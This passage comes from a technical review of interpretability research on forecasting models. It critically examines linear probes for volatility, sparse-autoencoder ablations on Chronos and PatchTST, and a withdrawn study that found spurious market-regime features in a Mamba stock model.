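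Huang and Wang then took the networks trained with squared error and replaced their output layers with the probe. For cycles of 30, 178 and 365 steps, this reduced the transformer's average absolute forecast error by 5.3%, 1.3% and 0.7%. The effect on squared error was mixed. The drop in absolute error confirms that some of the forecast error came from the output layer. A trading firm couldn't repair its own model this way, because fitting the probe requires the true volatility.

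Other versions replaced the exponential with softplus, log(1 + eˢ), where s is the weighted sum. The probes did about as well, with R² between 0.82 and 0.90, while the output layers scored between 0.72 and 0.82. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because with softplus even a perfect forecast requires s to be a nonlinear function of h.

### A formula for the estimate

Huang and Wang also fitted a probe after each stage of the transformer. For cycles of 178 and 365 steps, R² was about zero after the linear layer, jumped to about 0.9 when the network rescaled the list to length 1, and changed little afterwards. For cycles of 30 and 90 steps, the feed-forward stage added substantially more. Attention, the part that defines a transformer, contributed little except for the 30-step cycles.

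For the long cycles, they could therefore write most of the calculation as one formula:

ĥ = (Wx / ‖Wx‖) · B

Here x is the vector of 21 returns, W contains the weights of the linear layer, ‖Wx‖ is the norm of the vector Wx, and B contains the weights of the probe. With a 365-step cycle, the full formula had a median R² of 0.89, while the linear layer alone and the rescaling alone each scored about zero, so both steps were necessary.

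However, the formula as printed can't measure volatility. Doubling every return doubles both Wx and its length, so the estimate stays the same. The formula probably omits the linear layer's constant term, which common software adds by default. Suppose the layer produces only two numbers, a constant 1 and a weighted sum s of the returns.

| Weighted sum s | List before rescaling | List after rescaling |
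|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.89, 0.45 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.45, 0.89 |
| −2 | 1, −2 | 0.45, −0.89 |

The first number shrinks as returns get larger in either direction, so a linear probe can use it to estimate volatility. With 64 numbers, the length of the vector they form can depend on all 21 returns, and the estimate becomes a function of a weighted sum of the returns' squares and products. This is close to the rolling volatility estimates that traders already calculate. A researcher could test this explanation by doubling every return in a window, which should raise the estimate of h by log 4, or about 1.39.

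If the explanation is right, a linear layer with random weights would also respond to the size of the returns, so an untrained copy of the transformer might score quite well. Without a comparison to one, it is unclear how much of the R² of 0.9 comes from training.

The perceptron was harder to divide into stages because R² rose after its first layer and then improved gradually. When Huang and Wang inserted a rescaling step after the first linear layer, the perceptron behaved more like the transformer, so the clear stages seem to come mainly from rescaling.

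### Removing the volatility direction

To test whether the transformer uses what the probe reads, Huang and Wang removed the probe's direction at five points in the network, again for the 365-step cycle. Removing it right after the rescaling caused the largest rise in forecast error and made h much harder to read in later steps. This is good evidence that the forecast depends on the volatility estimate at that point.

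Removing the direction from the final activations barely changed the forecast, which is harder to explain. If the output layer relied on the direction the probe found there, removing it should have worsened the forecast the most. Several directions may carry the same information by that stage, so the output layer could still get it from the others.

The simulation with a 21-step cycle shows how a probe can mislead. R² stayed near zero until the network added the vector that identifies the asset, then jumped to about 1. Huang and Wang explain that the network can memorize the next volatility because the cycle has the same length as the input window. If every window starts at the same point in the cycle, an asset's next volatility is nearly the same each time, so the network can predict it from the asset's identity without using the returns. The highest R² in the study therefore came from a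 network that was not estimating volatility from returns. Shuffling the volatility values among windows of the same asset would have exposed this.

### How far the result goes

The experiment supports the limited conclusion that a network trained only to forecast can represent volatility, and that a researcher can find it with a linear probe. As Belinkov points out, the researcher has to choose which quantity to look for before fitting the probe.

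Huang and Wang acknowledge that their networks are very small and that real returns have more extreme values and sudden changes of regime. Their simulated volatility was also very persistent. In the main experiments, the persistence ρ was 0.999999 per step, so a disturbance takes about 693,000 steps to halve. Lowering ρ to 0.9999 reduced the transformer's R² to 0.29, even though a disturbance would still take about 6,900 steps to halve, or 27 years of daily data.

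This result may not rule out linear probes for real markets, since the probe probably failed because the volatility hardly varied. The volatility can't have changed too fast to measure, because 6,900 steps is far longer than a 21-step window. In the long run, the standard deviation of h is σ/√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. The paper's text gives σ as 0.02, but one of its figures gives 0.002. With the smaller value and ρ = 0.9999, h has a standard deviation of only 0.14, while an estimate of h from 21 returns has an error of about 0.31. With the larger value, h would have a standard deviation of 1.4 and should have been easy to read, so the smaller value fits the result better.

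Models fitted to daily stock returns often have a persistence of around 0.98 but much larger shocks. A probe might do considerably better than 0.29 under those conditions. Researchers could test this by lowering the persistence and enlarging the shocks together, while keeping the overall spread of volatility the same.

### Probes on real market data

The best evidence from real data comes from the order-message model of Mohl and colleagues. They probed it for order-flow imbalance and for realized volatility, which they define as the standard deviation of mid-price changes over the last 500 messages. The volatility probe had an R² of 0.51, compared with 0.15 for a copy with random weights and 0.23 for a model that used snapshots of the order book. Training had made recent volatility easier to read. But anyone with the price record can calculate realized volatility, so the result doesn't show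 that the model estimates a hidden state like h.

The results depended heavily on where the researchers probed. In transformers, they would normally probe the residual stream, the activations to which each layer adds its output. In this state-space model, probes of the residual stream reached an R² of at most 0.06 for volatility. The information was in the recurrent state, the memory the model carries from one message to the next. A low score in one part of a network therefore doesn't show that the whole network lacks the information.

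Mohl and colleagues also pushed the state toward high volatility, which made the model's forecast of the next price up to nine times as wide. Large pushes based on shuffled labels also widened the forecast, but far less. When the model then generated 50 messages, prices were no more volatile than after the shuffled-label pushes. Traded volume was about as easy to read from the state, with an R² of 0.50, but pushing it upward raised the median number of shares traded from 25 to 187. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a quantity affects the model's behaviour.

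Results for market regimes are weaker. In *FinRegimeBench*, Han and Qu (2026) trained networks on one market (stocks, currencies or cryptocurrencies) and applied them to another. The input was 30 numbers that summarize recent volatility and correlations. They sorted the activations into three groups by similarity, rather than relying on probes, and measured how well the groups matched labelled regimes. For some networks, the match was slightly better on average than when the 30 input numbers were sorted the same way, but the gains did not persist across market periods. Since the inputs already measured volatility, the networks may have had little room to improve on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* reports that regime structure found earlier in a stock model did not hold under stricter controls.

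In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) changed the models' activations directly instead of using a probe. They ran two general forecasting models, Toto and Chronos, on 128-day stretches of the NASDAQ-100 index. When they gave the activations for a calm period the same mean and standard deviation as those for a crash, the forecast turned sharply downward. The reverse change softened the forecasts made during crashes. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models represent market crashes as a concept. However, the intervention transfers all the information in the mean and standard deviation, including the direction of the price, so a representation of "falling series" could produce the same result. The study also used only three crashes and three calm periods.

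Acero fitted a probe to simulated market messages, where he knew the mix of traders, and then applied it to one day of NASDAQ messages from 2012. The estimated mix changed systematically over the day. He calls this an interpretation of real trading through the simulator, not a validated measurement, because no record exists of how many momentum traders were active that day. A probe fitted to simulated volatility would be similarly hard to validate, though researchers could at least check whether its readings predicted the size of later returns.

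## Sparse autoencoders on general forecasting models

Linear probes can find only quantities that researchers have chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate features that researchers then name. SAEs have been fitted to several general forecasting models, mostly using records of electricity use, weather and traffic, though one study also includes exchange rates.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

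As with a probe, the researcher starts by recording the activations at one layer of the frozen model. Each position in a series gives one list of numbers, x, which the SAE rewrites using its dictionary. Its encoder first gives every dictionary entry a score:

a = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc

Here W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are learned weights and constants. The dictionary often has several times as many entries as the layer has units. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves a short list of active entries, z. One common rule, TopK, keeps only the k largest scores. The decoder adds up the directions dᵢ that belong to the active entries:

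x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². For example, suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the encoder uses these directions as its weights, the constants are zero, and k is 1.

| Activations | Scores | Entry kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
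|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | Third | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0, 0.2, 0.76 | First | (1.0, 0) | 0.04 |

In the first row, both units are active, but the SAE describes them with only one entry. This is how a dictionary can separate features that a layer stores in superposition. In the second row, the SAE loses part of the activations, as real SAEs nearly always do.

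Other SAEs set negative scores to zero and add a penalty to the loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

In the first row, the first two entries could also reconstruct x exactly, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6. These add up to 2.8, while the third entry alone needs only 2.0, so the penalty favours using the third entry alone. The penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the third entry's activation is 1.5 instead of 2.

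### Naming the entries

Training does not label the entries. The simplest way to interpret an entry is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, did this for a small transformer that identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel. They report entries that respond to patterns typical of particular speakers. The training set had only 270 recordings, so an entry could easily reflect peculiarities of a few recordings.

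A language model can also write the names. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied models that predict outcomes such as death in intensive care. Their SAE learns when each entry is active and which measurements it involves. A language model named the entries from this information and the strongest examples, and four clinicians rated the results. Mean plausibility ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 on a Likert scale, which normally runs from 1 to 5. Traders could similarly rate names for market features, though a high rating would show that a name is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

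Artificial series allow a more objective way to label dictionary entries, because the researcher knows what each series contains. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) generated series with trends, seasonal cycles, level shifts and other properties. He labelled each entry with the property that correlated most strongly with its activation, or as "unknown" if no correlation passed a threshold.

Correlation can still give a feature the wrong name. Suppose a series stays at 10 and then jumps to 15. A feature that detects the jump and stays active afterwards correlates with "level shift up", and so does one that responds to any value above 12. A series that stays at 15 throughout would distinguish them.

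### 392 ablations on Chronos

Mishra applied this method to Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series. Chronos sorts each value into one of 4,096 bins and predicts future bins much as a language model predicts words. A 24-layer encoder processes the past, and a 24-layer decoder produces the forecast. Mishra trained SAEs at six points in the model, each with 8,192 entries, of which 64 could be active at a time.

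To test whether the model uses a feature, he set the feature's activation to zero, decoded the remaining features and put the result back into the model. He scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of sampled forecasts with the outcome. A score of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse. The test data (ETT) record the load and oil temperature of electrical transformers.

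| Encoder layer | Features removed, one at a time | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Block 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Block 23, first run | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Block 23, longer run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested and that the other features can't replace the lost information.

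Mishra found that 1,024 features in block 11, in the middle of the encoder, had the label "level shift up", about half of the named features there. Seasonal features were most common in the final block. Because block 11 also had the largest single effect, he suggests that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognizing cycles.

The evidence for this link is indirect because it comes from comparing whole layers. The paper doesn't report the label of the feature that caused the rise of 38.61. Block 11 also had fewer than ten features for downward shifts, which is odd for a layer that detects abrupt changes in general.

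Across all six points, only 17.2% of the features got a name. The share rose from 4.9% in block 5 to 25.8% in block 11 and 59.8% in block 23. The share of features that were active at all rose almost identically, from 4.8% to 23.3% and 54.0%. Mishra interprets the rise in named features as growing semantic richness, but a feature that is never active can't correlate with anything, so much of the rise may just reflect how many features each SAE used. The 17.2% would then be less discouraging, since most of the unnamed features may be unused.

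### Could reconstruction error explain the result?

Each ablated run differs from normal operation in two ways. It lacks one feature, and it also replaces the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect copy. Mishra defines the effect of an ablation as the CRPS afterwards minus the "original" CRPS. If "original" means the untouched model, the effect of removing feature j has two parts:

Δⱼ = [CRPS(x̂) − CRPS(x)] + [CRPS(x̂ without j) − CRPS(x̂)]

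The first part is the performance lost by using the SAE at all, which is the same for every feature. Only the second part measures the effect of feature j. The paper doesn't report a run through the SAE with all the features in place, so readers can't separate the two parts. The following invented numbers show what could happen.

| Run | CRPS | Change from the original model | Change from the complete SAE |
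|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.20 | | |
| SAE with all features | 3.57 | +2.37 | |
| SAE without feature A | 3.57 | +2.37 | 0 |
| SAE without feature B | 3.54 | +2.34 | −0.03 |

Feature A has no effect here, and removing feature B improves the forecast. Yet both would count as features whose removal made the forecast worse.

The longer run on block 23 looks very much like this. The 200 effects had a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of only 0.03. It would be surprising if 200 different features mattered almost equally, but an offset of about 2.37 shared by all the effects would produce this pattern.

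When Mishra removed the features cumulatively, the CRPS was 3.59 at the start and 3.58 after 200 removals. If each feature carried information that the others could not replace, removing 200 should have worsened the forecast far more than removing one. In the first run on the same block, removing 64 features together even lowered the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra calls this paradoxical and suggests that some features help on other kinds of data but hurt on ETT. That may be true, but removing such features one at a time should also have improved the forecast. A large increase in error common to every single-feature removal would hide those improvements.

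This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and a run with the complete SAE would show whether it is right. The median rise in block 11 was 1.26. A shared increase of about that size would leave most of the rise of 38.61 unexplained, so at least a few features in that block probably do matter.

How much they matter is uncertain. Removing 64 features from block 11 together brought the CRPS to 25.32, a total smaller than the rise attributed to removing just one feature, even though both tests seem to have used the same 64. Mishra acknowledges that these runs, with four sampled forecasts per window, have limited statistical precision. Setting a feature that is always strongly active to zero could also cause a large error because the later layers would receive activations unlike any they had processed before. Replacing its activation with the average would disrupt the model less.

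### A small network that barely responds

Yıldırım (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*. He studied PatchTST, a transformer that cuts each series into patches, and reduced it to a single layer. On standard benchmarks, this version's forecasts were broadly comparable to the published three-layer version's. He then trained SAEs on the activations inside the layer's feed-forward step, a small MLP that processes each patch separately.

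If this step stored many features in superposition, a larger dictionary should recover more of them. Yıldırım therefore compared dictionaries with 0.5 entries per unit in the step to dictionaries with 4. He replaced the activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the forecast error. Across eight datasets and four forecast horizons, the results for the two sizes differed by 0.214 percentage points on average.

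In another test, he multiplied the activations of the ten most active features by five. The forecasts moved by an average of 0.031, where 1 is the standard deviation of the series in the training data. The largest shift was 0.061.

Yıldırım concludes that good forecasts on these benchmarks don't require superposition, which may explain why simple linear models do so well on them. In support of this, the small dictionaries already preserved the forecast to within 2% in most cases, so the larger ones had little left to improve. But this also means the comparison could miss extra features that mattered only slightly or rarely to the forecast, since they would hardly change the average error.

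As the abstract also states, large portions of the big dictionaries remained inactive, but this was mainly on road traffic, where more than half the entries were unused at three of the four horizons. On most other datasets, fewer than 7% were unused. The larger dictionaries consistently reconstructed the activations better, so they captured additional structure, but it did not improve the forecasts.

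### The exchange-rate results

Exchange rates are the only financial data in either study. For these, the feed-forward step had 32 units, so the small dictionary had 16 entries and the large one had 128. The table shows how much the forecast error changed with each dictionary and when Yıldırım removed the feed-forward step's entire output.

| Forecast horizon | 16 entries | 128 entries | Step removed | Forecast shift after amplification |
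|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | +0.98% | +0.93% | +14.1% | 0.013 |
| 192 steps | +0.28% | +0.63% | −6.6% | 0.038 |
| 336 steps | −0.49% | −0.20% | +2.1% | 0.018 |
| 720 steps | +1.71% | +1.38% | +6.6% | 0.034 |

Results for the two dictionary sizes differed by 0.255 percentage points on average, slightly more than the average difference across all the datasets. The larger dictionary did worse at two of the four horizons. Each setting used a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

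The result is clearest at the 96-step horizon, where the feed-forward step helped the forecast and 16 dictionary entries preserved about 93% of its contribution. At 192 steps, removing the feed-forward step improved the forecast, so no dictionary could find features in that step that improve the forecast overall.

The shifts after amplification are also small compared with the forecast errors. At 96 steps, the root mean squared error was about 0.31, so a shift of 0.013 is about 4% of the error. At the other horizons, the shifts were between 3% and 9% of the error.

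These results don't imply that market models in general have few features. An exchange rate tends to stay near its latest value, so a network can forecast its level fairly well without representing much else. PatchTST processes each series separately, so it could not learn how one currency responds to another. Yıldırım suggests that models of many assets together might need superposition to store market regimes and links between assets. He also didn't name any features, so the experiment can't show whether the 16 entries correspond to anything a currency trader would recognize.

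### Models, data or tests?

The data are unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. Mishra ran his ablations on ETT, and four of Yıldırım's eight datasets also come from ETT. Yıldırım's small network responded weakly on those four too.

The models differ much more. Chronos forecasts many kinds of series and has 1,024 activations at each position, while Yıldırım trained a separate network for each dataset, with as few as 16. A model with a wider range of tasks is more likely to learn many features, and other work on large models reports them. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) found sparse features in Chronos-2, a later model, that matched coherent patterns over time. *TimeSAE* reports that changing individual features in another pretrained model, MOMENT-1-large, had predictable, linear effects on the output. Its SAE explained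 79% of the variation in the activations, so the unexplained 21% could affect ablations there as well.

However, *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* found that leading forecasting models have redundant components in their middle layers and are robust to large ablations. This makes it less likely that every feature in Chronos is irreplaceable.

The tests probably explain much of the difference. In Yıldırım's reconstruction figures, his SAEs changed the error very little, from a slight improvement to a 3.3% rise. If the inference about Chronos is right, the SAE in its final encoder block roughly tripled the CRPS, from about 1.2 to 3.6.

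Mishra put his SAE in the residual stream, so any reconstruction error affected everything the next layer received. Yıldırım's SAE replaced only the activations inside the feed-forward step, and the rest of the information went around it unchanged. This protected the forecast from reconstruction errors but also limited how far any feature could move it.

### Ablations with a better baseline

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, describe a test that avoids the problem with the Chronos ablations. They compare two runs that both pass through the SAE:

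effect of feature i = error(x̂ without i) − error(x̂)

Both terms include the effect of reconstruction error, so a useless feature scores about zero. A further check subtracts only the feature's contribution, zᵢdᵢ, from the model's original activations. If both tests give similar results, the effect doesn't depend on the SAE's reconstruction errors. The evaluation protocol also gives separate scores for reconstruction, the coherence of each feature, and how well each feature matches measurable properties of the series, since success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others.

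They also designed an SAE for time series in which some dictionary entries are shared by all input variables and others belong to only one. In a market model, price and volume could share an entry for sudden jumps but have separate entries for their own patterns. The encoder computes whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is, which reduces the shrinking of feature strengths that an ordinary sparsity penalty causes.

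A further term in the loss discourages the active features from changing between neighbouring patches that look alike. The strength of this term depends on the distance D between the patches, after scaling:

w = exp(−D² / 2)

Identical patches have a weight of 1. This weighting suits smooth series better than returns. If returns are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two long patches is about √2, which gives nearly every pair a weight of about 0.37. The term would then apply almost equally everywhere and do little to distinguish a continuing pattern from a new one.

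Liu and Xie tested this SAE on PatchTST with three ETT datasets and one weather dataset. It changed the forecasts less than four other types of SAE did, and 4.3% to 26.4% less than the next best. However, they gave only their own SAE extra training to preserve the forecasts, so the comparison favours it. On DLinear, the linear model, two of the other types did better. Their SAE also had 205 to 251 active features per patch, far too many for someone to read as an explanation of a single forecast.

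A few individual features gave more encouraging results. Two shared features tracked how steeply the series was rising or falling, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72. Two features for single variables tracked volatility, each with a correlation of 0.60. The researchers picked these examples for their high correlations, so these features are not typical.

For each selected feature, Liu and Xie chose a control feature that was active about as often but correlated less with the property. Removing the shared features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For the features of single variables, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others.

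This result is compatible with Yıldırım's results, even though both studies used PatchTST and ETT, because a feature can have twice the effect of its control and still change the forecast very little. It also suggests that slope and volatility are good candidates for features in market models, where a researcher could calculate both directly from prices.

Kalnāre and colleagues used another intervention, activation patching, which uses no SAE and so has no reconstruction error. They took a recording that the network had assigned to the wrong speaker and replaced some of the network's activations on it with those from a correctly classified recording of the right speaker. Replacing the output of all the attention heads in the first layer raised the probability of the right answer from 0.11 to nearly 1. The large effect is not very surprising, because this replacement transfers a great deal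 of information about the second recording.

Replacing one attention head's output raised the probability by about 0.68, but the effects of replacing it one time step at a time added up to only 0.43. The combined effect of several parts of a network can therefore be larger than the sum of their separate effects, so even well-designed ablations of single features can underestimate the effect of a group.

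### Features in untrained networks

A convincing name for a feature also doesn't prove that the network learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which of the words marked in new examples activated the feature.

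In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. So the SAEs seem to have found structure that was already in the text and that the random layers preserved.

However, the features differed in a way that the standard scores did not reflect. Most features in the random models responded to only one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

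The same could happen with Chronos. An untrained copy would still receive different bins before and after a jump in the series, so an SAE could find a feature in it that correlates with "level shift up". To test this, a researcher could randomize the weights of Chronos, train new SAEs on it and apply Mishra's naming rule. If about as many features got names as in the trained model, the names would be little evidence of what Chronos had learned. Yıldırım cites this problem as his reason for measuring effects on forecasts instead of relying on how interpretable the features look.

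It is hard to predict how market models would do in such a test. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that ideas in language often correspond to rare words, which are easy to pick out from the input, whereas useful ideas in chess may not be rare. In a return series, a sudden jump resembles a rare word and could easily produce a feature in a random network. Volatility is always present to some degree and takes many returns to estimate, so a clear volatility feature would be better evidence of learning.

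## Sparse autoencoders on a model trained on US stocks

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a model trained on US share prices. An earlier version of the paper reported that SAE features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect score. The researchers later traced this result to two flaws in their experiment and withdrew it, along with four other findings.

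### The model and its selective gate

The data cover 50 large companies in the S&P 500 from 2004 to 2025. For each stock and day, the model receives 33 numbers. They include recent returns, volatility, momentum and trading volume, and measures of the whole market such as the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. The model takes 60 days at a time and predicts the stock's return over the next five days.

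It is a six-layer Mamba, a type of state-space model, with 5.7 million parameters. Each layer has 512 channels, and each channel carries a state h from day to day. In simplified form, the update is:

hₜ = exp(Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's input on day t, A is a learned negative number, and Bₜ is a weight that depends on the input. Δₜ is the selective gate, a positive number that the model also calculates from the input. With A = −1 and Bₜ = 1, the gate has the following effect.

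| Gate | Share of the old state kept | Weight on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.72 | 49% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 |

A larger gate makes the state depend more on today and less on the past. This could help in a crash, when older prices quickly become irrelevant, so the researchers checked whether the gate changed with market conditions. They also trained an SAE on each layer's state and looked for features that distinguished market regimes.

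### Where the regime labels came from

Roy and colleagues labeled the days by fitting a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values for the observed variables, and the market has some probability of switching states each day. The fitting procedure finds the values and probabilities that best explain the data, then assigns each day to a state.

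They used three states and four variables: the S&P 500's daily return, its 20-day volatility, the gap between ten-year and three-month government bond yields, and the market's return above the risk-free rate. They called the state with the highest average return "bull" and the one with the lowest "bear". Half the days were bull, 37.8% were sideways and 12.2% were bear.

The yield gap and the market's excess return were also among the model's 33 inputs, and a third input, the VIX, closely follows volatility. This is label leakage, because the label came from data the model also received. For example, if a crisis meant any day with the VIX above 30, a feature that merely copied the VIX would identify crises perfectly.

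The other flaw was that the model was trained to predict the regime label as well as returns, as an auxiliary task with a weight of 0.1 in the loss. This pushed the model to represent the labels that the researchers later found in its features.

### From 1.00 to 0.398

The researchers measured how well a classifier could identify regimes from the features with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the days labelled "bear" by the classifier that really are bear days, and recall is the share of real bear days that it finds:

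F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a classifier labels 100 days as bear, 60 of them correctly, and there are 120 bear days in total, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three regimes, so a rare regime counts as much as a common one.

Last-layer features originally had a macro-F1 of 1.00. The researchers then removed the three leaking inputs, dropped the auxiliary task, and chose companies by their index membership at the time instead of using a present-day list. They also tested a composite label built from data the model had not received.

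| What the classifier used | Macro-F1, original label | Macro-F1, independent label |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, trained model | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| SAE features, untrained model | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Trained model's activations, no SAE | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| The 30 remaining inputs, logistic regression | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The features were worse at predicting the original label than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, applied to the raw inputs. They were only slightly better than features from a model with random weights. Roy and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned a representation of market regimes.

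On the original label, the SAE features had an accuracy of 77.6% but a macro-F1 of only 0.398, which suggests that one regime made up most of the test days. The random baseline's macro-F1 of 0.077 is what a classifier would score by assigning every day to a regime that covered 13% of them. With the regimes so unevenly represented, small differences between the scores mean little.

A different problem with the independent label is that it may not be predictable from the inputs. Logistic regression, a recurrent network and a method based on decision trees all scored between 0.316 and 0.347 on it, close to the random baseline. If nothing can predict the label, its absence from the model's features is weak evidence about the model. A better test would use a label that simple methods can partly predict.

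### Why the perfect score needed both flaws

To find out which flaw was responsible, the researchers compared all four combinations.

| | With the auxiliary task | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the leaking inputs | 1.00 | about 0.37–0.40 |
| Without the leaking inputs | about 0.37–0.40 | 0.398 |

Neither flaw had much effect alone. The leaking inputs may have made the regime label easy to calculate, while the auxiliary task trained the model to calculate it. Training on returns alone would have done little to make the model combine those inputs into a label, and without them the model would have had too little information to learn the auxiliary task well. Fixing either flaw would have made the score collapse, so a researcher who fixed only one could easily have concluded that it alone had caused the high score.

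The original result had passed several common checks. The score dropped when the researchers shuffled the labels, and it stayed near 1.00 on later years and on separate tests for the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. These checks can't detect this kind of leakage. Shuffling breaks the relation between the labels and the inputs, so the score drops whether or not that relation comes from leakage. The relation is also the same in every period, so the score stays high on the other tests.

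### The other withdrawn findings

The earlier version described layer 2 as a crisis detector and layers 3 and 4 as noise filters, based on how their gates differed between regimes. In the corrected experiment, the average gate stayed between 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and regime. In the last layer it was 0.732 in bear markets and 0.725 in bull markets. With A = −1, the state would keep 48.1% of its previous value in a bear market and 48.4% in a bull market. The average gate varied very little, and the regime explained only 6% to 17% of that variation, depending on the layer.

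The earlier analysis had also found, using a standard significance test, that nearly all 512 channels in each layer responded to regimes. With more than 200,000 windows, such a test can detect tiny differences. The windows are also far from independent, since all 50 stocks share the same label on a given day. The label changed only 97 times in 4,647 days, so the data contain 98 regime periods.

Another withdrawn finding was that ablating "bear" features had 14 times as large an effect on bear-market data as on other data. The researchers had selected those features for their association with the bear label, which made the test circular. When they selected features by how much their activations varied, the ablations had nearly the same effect in all three regimes. This was probably partly because the standard test removed 50 features when only 67 of the 32,768 entries in the last layer's dictionary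 were in use, so it would have removed most of what the SAE represented.

Ablating all the active features in the last layer raised the squared error of the return forecasts by 0.122, from about 0.002. If both figures use the same units, the typical error on a five-day return grew from about 4% to 35%. Always predicting zero would be far more accurate. The ablation disrupted the calculation, but that is not evidence that the features contained useful information about returns. Roy and colleagues treat the result only as a sign that the features are connected to the output.

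The earlier version also reported that features became more specific in later layers, from 251 polysemantic features in layer 1 to 66 with a single meaning in layer 5 (the last, since they count from zero). In the corrected experiment, only one of 409 active features across all layers counted as having a single meaning. The measure was the entropy of a feature's activity across regimes:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

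Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the feature's activation rates in the three regimes, scaled to add up to 1. H is 0 for a feature that is active in only one regime and 1 for a feature that is equally active in all three. The researchers counted features with H above 0.7 as strongly polysemantic.

This measures whether a feature distinguishes regimes, not whether it has a single meaning. A feature for "the price rose over two days" would have a clear meaning but might be equally active in every regime. The cut-off is also strict. A feature that is active on 20% of bear days and 10% of other days has an H of about 0.95, close to the average in every layer, and would count as strongly polysemantic. The result rules out features that are active almost only in one regime, but many features could still have simple names.

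Finally, the researchers had reported that sudden changes in the features signalled regime changes with perfect precision, but that figure came from a detector that almost never signalled a change. They retested the claim by shifting the true dates of the regime changes along the calendar 1,000 times, which preserves the lengths of the regimes but breaks their link to the features. In the retest, precision was 0.022 on the true dates and averaged 0.021 on the shifted ones.

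### Features that follow financial stress

A few features matched economic measures that the model had not received. One correlated at 0.79 with the St. Louis Fed's index of financial stress. Another correlated at 0.77 with that index and at 0.72 with official US recession dates.

Even these features may only reproduce the model's inputs. The model still received recent volatility, and the strongest correlation between a feature and volatility was 0.84. Financial stress and volatility usually rise together, so a feature that tracks one will also track the other. The features had at most weak correlations with VVIX, which measures the expected volatility of the VIX, and modest negative correlations with SKEW, which measures the crash risk implied by option prices. Roy and colleagues also think the features probably encode volatility.

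A partial correlation could test this by measuring how closely a feature f follows the stress index s once volatility v is taken into account:

r(f, s | v) = (r_fs − r_fv × r_sv) / √((1 − r_fv²)(1 − r_sv²))

Suppose the feature has a correlation of 0.79 with the stress index and 0.88 with volatility, and the index has a correlation of 0.90 with volatility. The numerator of the partial correlation between the feature and the index, controlling for volatility, is 0.79 − 0.88 × 0.90 = −0.002, so the partial correlation is about zero. The feature would then contain no linear information about stress beyond what volatility provides. Repeating the analysis on the untrained model would show whether such features appear without training.

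The match with recessions depends on only two episodes, in 2007–09 and 2020. When the researchers trained a classifier without data from one crisis and tested it on that crisis, the features did not help. For the pandemic, the average of the classifier's accuracy on recession days and its accuracy on other days was 53.4% with the features, compared with 53.5% with the raw inputs and 50% for guessing.

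### A model with no skill

The model's return forecasts had an R² of about −0.008, slightly worse than always predicting the average return. A model that has learned nothing useful about returns may have no market features to find, so the study can't show which features a successful trading model contains.

R² penalizes forecasts that vary too much, so a forecast can have a negative R² and still rank stocks usefully. For example, a forecast with a correlation of 0.05 with returns would also have an R² of −0.008 if its swings were three times too large. Sorting the stocks by forecast and comparing their later returns would show whether this model can rank them.

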